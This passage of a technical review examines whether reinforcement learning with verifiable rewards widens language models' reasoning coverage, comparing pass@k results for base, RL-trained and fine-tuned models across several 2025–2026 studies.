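Lucky guesses become a problem when answers are short. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time. A checker that wrongly accepts one response in 1,000 would also mark a problem as solved within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time, even if every response were wrong.

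Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems and gave at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The RL model also had 25, with sound solutions to 23. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that a model could occasionally answer without reasoning. Of the hard problems that remained, the base model had sound solutions to five of six, excluding one unclear case, and the RL model to four of six. These results suggest that guessing doesn't explain most of the base model's rare successes, though the AIME sample is tiny.

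Another approach counts an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) as more favourable to RLVR under this kind of measure, which can show gains that ordinary pass@k misses. Suppose a base model gets the right answer in 1% of attempts but reasons soundly in only 0.01%, and RL raises both rates to 5%. With 1,024 attempts, both models almost certainly get the right answer, but the base model has only about a 10% chance of producing a sound solution.

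A gain on this measure would show that RL made sound reasoning more common. To show that RL made unsolved problems reliably solvable, researchers would also have to find problems for which the base model gave no sound solution in a very large number of attempts, then report how often the RL model solves them in one attempt.

### The base model catches up

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues published the best-known comparison of base and RL models given many attempts at each problem. Their mathematics tests covered Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested two models on programming and one on mathematics problems with images, but these "base" models had already been instruction-tuned or distilled.

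Each model generated up to 1,024 responses to each problem on AIME 2024 and AMC, another American school competition, and mostly 128 on the other mathematics sets. The RL models led with one response per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them, usually when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Two stronger RL models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, initially led by up to nearly 30 points on AIME 2024, but their base models eventually overtook them too.

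On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the RL version solved one problem that the base model didn't and failed on four that the base model solved. The programming result is useful because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

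Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves so they could measure the change over time. They trained it on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500.

| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
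| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Coverage hardly changed in the first 150 steps, while single-attempt accuracy more than doubled. After that, accuracy improved slowly and coverage fell. Three of the five other RL algorithms tested scored 0.1 to 0.6 points above the base model at 256 attempts on Omni-MATH. The results show that this kind of training added little or no coverage, but they don't support the claim that RL always reduces it.

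Raising the RL model's sampling temperature restored only a little of the lost coverage. Yue and colleagues raised it until the model's average uncertainty about the next token matched the base model's, but the base model still solved more problems at large k.

### GRPO favours solutions that are already likely

Coverage may be lost partly because GRPO does little to reinforce rare correct responses. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) studied this with proofs in Lean, where a program checks every step. A lucky final answer can't pass, so pass@k measures complete, valid proofs.

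Andre He and colleagues used GRPO to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each, and tested it on 200 others. The trained model clearly did better than the starting model with up to 16 attempts per theorem, but the starting model did better when both had many more, up to 512. To find out why, they took the first 800 training theorems and ranked the 32 attempted proofs of each by their probability before training. GRPO usually made the most likely correct proofs more likely, but it almost never raised the probability of the rarest correct ones.

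Making rare proofs more likely helps most when the model has many attempts. Suppose training raises every correct response's probability by 20%. For a theorem the model proves in half its attempts, pass@1 rises from 50% to 60%, but pass@512 hardly changes. For a theorem with a success rate of 1 in 512, pass@1 hardly changes, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. If GRPO raises the probability of only the likely proofs, it misses this gain at pass@512.

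He and colleagues say that the GRPO objective doesn't itself favour likely responses, and suspect that the bias comes from how the optimiser updates the weights. They tried two remedies. The first reduces the reward for a correct proof by up to 25%, with the most likely proof in the group losing the most. The second takes several gradient steps on each batch. Clipping stops the probability of likely proofs from rising further after the first steps, so later steps act more on the rare ones. Both remedies improved results when the model was allowed many attempts.

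With both remedies and more training theorems, the model proved 88.8% of the held-out theorems within 128 attempts, compared with 83.1% for the starting model. DeepSeek's GRPO-trained version reached 87.5%, so existing RL recipes don't always reduce the share of theorems proved within 128 attempts. These figures don't show whether the model learned to reliably prove any theorem that was practically impossible for it before. The main experiments also used training theorems that an earlier, very large search had already solved.

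Penalising wrong responses may preserve diversity better than rewarding correct ones. *CoRPO* (2025) cites evidence that penalising only wrong responses improves pass@k at every k, while rewarding only correct ones reduces diversity.

### A mixed replication in 2026

Cai and colleagues provide a more recent check on Yue and colleagues' result, because they ran ordinary RLVR as a baseline for their own method. They trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested each on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Pass@256 fell by 0.5 points on average, but it rose in seven of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, fell in six and stayed the same in two. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost an average of 15 points, while Qwen3-8B gained 14.

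The gain for Qwen3-8B may come from a faulty baseline. Cai and colleagues report that it scored 20.3% on MATH500 before training, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 76.0% for Qwen3-8B-Base. If the test cut responses short or missed correct answers in an unexpected format, it would count problems the model can solve as unsolved. RL could then appear to add ability when it only changed the length or format of responses.

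### Longer training

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL* for longer training. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and ran GRPO for a long time. To let the model keep changing, they periodically reset the reference for the KL penalty to a recent version of the model.

Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on *ProRL*, tested the resulting models on about 3,400 questions, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each. The second version solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so the difference is good evidence of a net loss of coverage.

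Some of the gains from RL look real. On three kinds of generated puzzle, including colouring a graph with 20 vertices, the first version of the RL model stayed ahead of the base model up to the largest number of attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the RL model started ahead, at 28% against 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model reached 40% and the RL model only 30%.

Wu and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on some of the questions. On newly solved olympiad problems, the average probability per token was about 10% higher under the RL model. Over 1,000 tokens, an increase of that size would make a response about 10⁴² times as likely. Long RL can therefore make certain solutions far more likely even if it changes each token's probability only slightly.

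A question counted among the 48 gains if the model solved it even once in thousands of attempts, so the gains don't show that the model could solve these questions reliably. The RL run used answer checkers and reference resets, but its starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so even the best evidence for prolonged RL comes from a model that had outside help before the run began.

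### How small probabilities can compound

Each round of RL samples from a model that earlier rounds have changed, so repeated small improvements can make a practically impossible problem solvable. Suppose a problem needs four steps, and the base model gets each step right 3% of the time. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on each step, the success rate on the whole problem rises by a much larger factor.

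| Stage | Each step correct | All four steps correct | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3% | 1 in 1.2 million | 0.02% |
| After round 1 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% |
| After round 2 | 30% | 0.8% | 88% |
| After round 3 | 90% | 66% | Over 99.9% |

Training on the full problem would achieve almost nothing at first, because no attempt would succeed. But on a problem that needs only one of the steps, 62% of groups of 32 attempts would include at least one success, so training could start there. This works only if the skill transfers from the easier problems to the full problem.

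Sampling whole responses from the base model would take 1.2 million attempts for each success. But a sampler that could check every step would need only about 33 tries per step, or 133 in total. So repeated RL has an advantage in this example only if the sampler has no reliable way to judge partial solutions.

Losses can compound too. If each of 50 updates makes a rare method 10% less likely, a method that started in 1% of responses ends up in about 1 in 19,000. This may help explain why longer training reduced coverage in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Wu and colleagues saw a similar decline when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO. On OlympiadBench, pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 steps. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, it rose from 70.0% to 73.3% partway through training, a gain of one problem, but ended at 66.7%.

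### Combining skills and using tools

Tasks that require several dependent actions are a good place to look for this compounding. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two independent searches, while others needed a chain of searches, such as finding a film's director and then looking up the director's nationality.

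They ran GRPO on 200 questions, rewarding only exact answers, and compared the result with a model fine-tuned on expert search sequences for the same questions. Each model then had 64 attempts at 100 new questions of each kind, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt.

| Questions | Base model solved | RL model solved | Gained by RL | Lost by RL | Fine-tuned model solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
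| Separate searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 | 85 |
| Chained searches | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 | 73 |

Zhai and colleagues have weak evidence for their conclusion that RL expanded the agent's abilities on chained searches. If RL had made no difference, a split between gains and losses at least as uneven as five to one would still occur 22% of the time. The gains and losses were the same on both kinds of question, so the comparison with the base model doesn't show a special benefit for chained searches. Since the reward required an exact match, some of the gain might also come from learning how to phrase answers.

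The comparison with fine-tuning is stronger. On chained searches, the RL model solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model didn't, and the fine-tuned model solved one that the RL model didn't. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. But fine-tuning on these particular demonstrations reduced the base model's coverage, so the result shows only that RL worked better than imitating them, not that it went beyond what the base model could do.

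RL did not make the model reliable on the newly solved questions as a group. The base and RL models were almost equally accurate on chained searches with only one attempt per question. A base model that fails a question 64 times could still have a success rate of up to 4.6% on it, so more attempts might have solved some of these questions without RL.

*KARL*, the other work on search agents, compared its models over at most 16 attempts. Neither test is enough to show whether RL gives tool-using agents abilities they lacked. A better test would use tasks in which many actions depend on earlier ones, allow thousands of attempts, and report how often the RL agent solves each task that the base agent never solved.

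### Teaching a few solutions before RL

If the model never solves a problem, it can't learn from that problem directly with GRPO, so Cai and colleagues use a teacher to provide a few solutions. Each round of their curriculum has three stages.

1. Sample up to 256 responses to each training problem to measure its difficulty for the current model.
2. Choose ten problems that the model solves only rarely and ten that it hasn't solved, and fine-tune it on a teacher's solutions to them.
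3. Run GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty, keeping enough that the model can sometimes solve.

After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the base models. Across all five models, the base versions failed to solve a test problem within 256 attempts in 538 cases, and the trained versions solved 226 of these. The total number of unsolved cases fell by only 188, because the trained versions failed in about 38 cases that the base versions had solved.

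After training, the models still couldn't reliably solve most of the hard problems. On AIME 2024, pass@1 after training was between 0% and 10%, depending on the model. The baseline issues described earlier also affect these results. In addition, the paper lists 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but its pass@256 scores imply about 53. Excluding that model, the curriculum solved 173 of 452 problems.

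Even if the gain is real, RL alone didn't produce it. The main comparison is between the full curriculum and ordinary RLVR, so it can't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of choosing suitable problems. A useful control would be to fine-tune on the same solutions without the RL stage.

### Fine-tuning on outside demonstrations

An outside solution can supply a fact or method that the model would practically never find by sampling. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, which the RL model they tested did not. Wu and colleagues compared fine-tuning and RL using the same starting model and dataset. On Minerva, RL scored higher with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but fine-tuning scored higher with 256 (66.9% against 55.2%). *The Hidden Costs and Measurement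 Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that adding knowledge through fine-tuning or distillation before RLVR typically beats GRPO alone.

Training on expert solutions can also make a model worse if their style is too unfamiliar. In *Finetuning with Sampling*, Karan, Chen and Du (2026) address this by rewriting the solutions before training. Their method resembles the Metropolis–Hastings sampler that Karan and Du used for power sampling.

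1. Show the base model a question and an expert's solution, and have it begin a solution in its own words.
2. Revise the response by the same kind of repeated rewriting, with the expert's solution still in the prompt, but favour text that the base model would find likely without seeing that solution.
3. Fine-tune the model on the final versions, without the expert's solution in the prompt.

The expert solutions came from GPT-5 for chemistry and from the dataset for mathematics. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on new problems.

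| Training method | Chemistry, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Harder MATH problems, Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| Fine-tuning on original expert solutions | 61.8% | 24.3% |
| GRPO | Not reported | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on rewritten solutions | 66.0% | 49.5% |
| Rewritten solutions, then GRPO | Not reported | 54.5% |

In mathematics, the original solutions lowered accuracy, but the rewritten ones raised it by 18 points. The comparison with GRPO is less certain. The GRPO model scored only 31.3% on MATH500, which comes from the same dataset and includes easier problems, so the tests may have handled formatting differently.

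Karan and colleagues also tested Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on chemistry, where the trained model stayed ahead of the base model up to the largest number of attempts. On some questions that the base model did not solve in any observed attempt, the trained model's success rate reached as much as 67.2%, with the help of GPT-5's solutions to other chemistry questions.

The reported success rates of 67.2% and 53.1% fit 43 and 34 successes in 64 attempts. If 64 was the largest k, the base model could have failed every attempt and still had a true success rate of a few per cent. Some of the questions are multiple choice. Random guessing would almost certainly answer one of these correctly within 64 attempts, so a complete failure would suggest that the base model consistently chose a wrong option. Training might then have corrected that error instead of teaching a new skill.

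Even this method's target distribution is a reweighted base model. It keeps the base model's relative probabilities for responses that match the expert's solution in content or correctness, and gives all other responses zero probability. If a right/wrong check decides which responses match, the target is the filtered model. The expert's solution makes it practical to sample from this target, because the search starts from a correct response. A sampler with only the question and the base model might need millions of attempts to find one.
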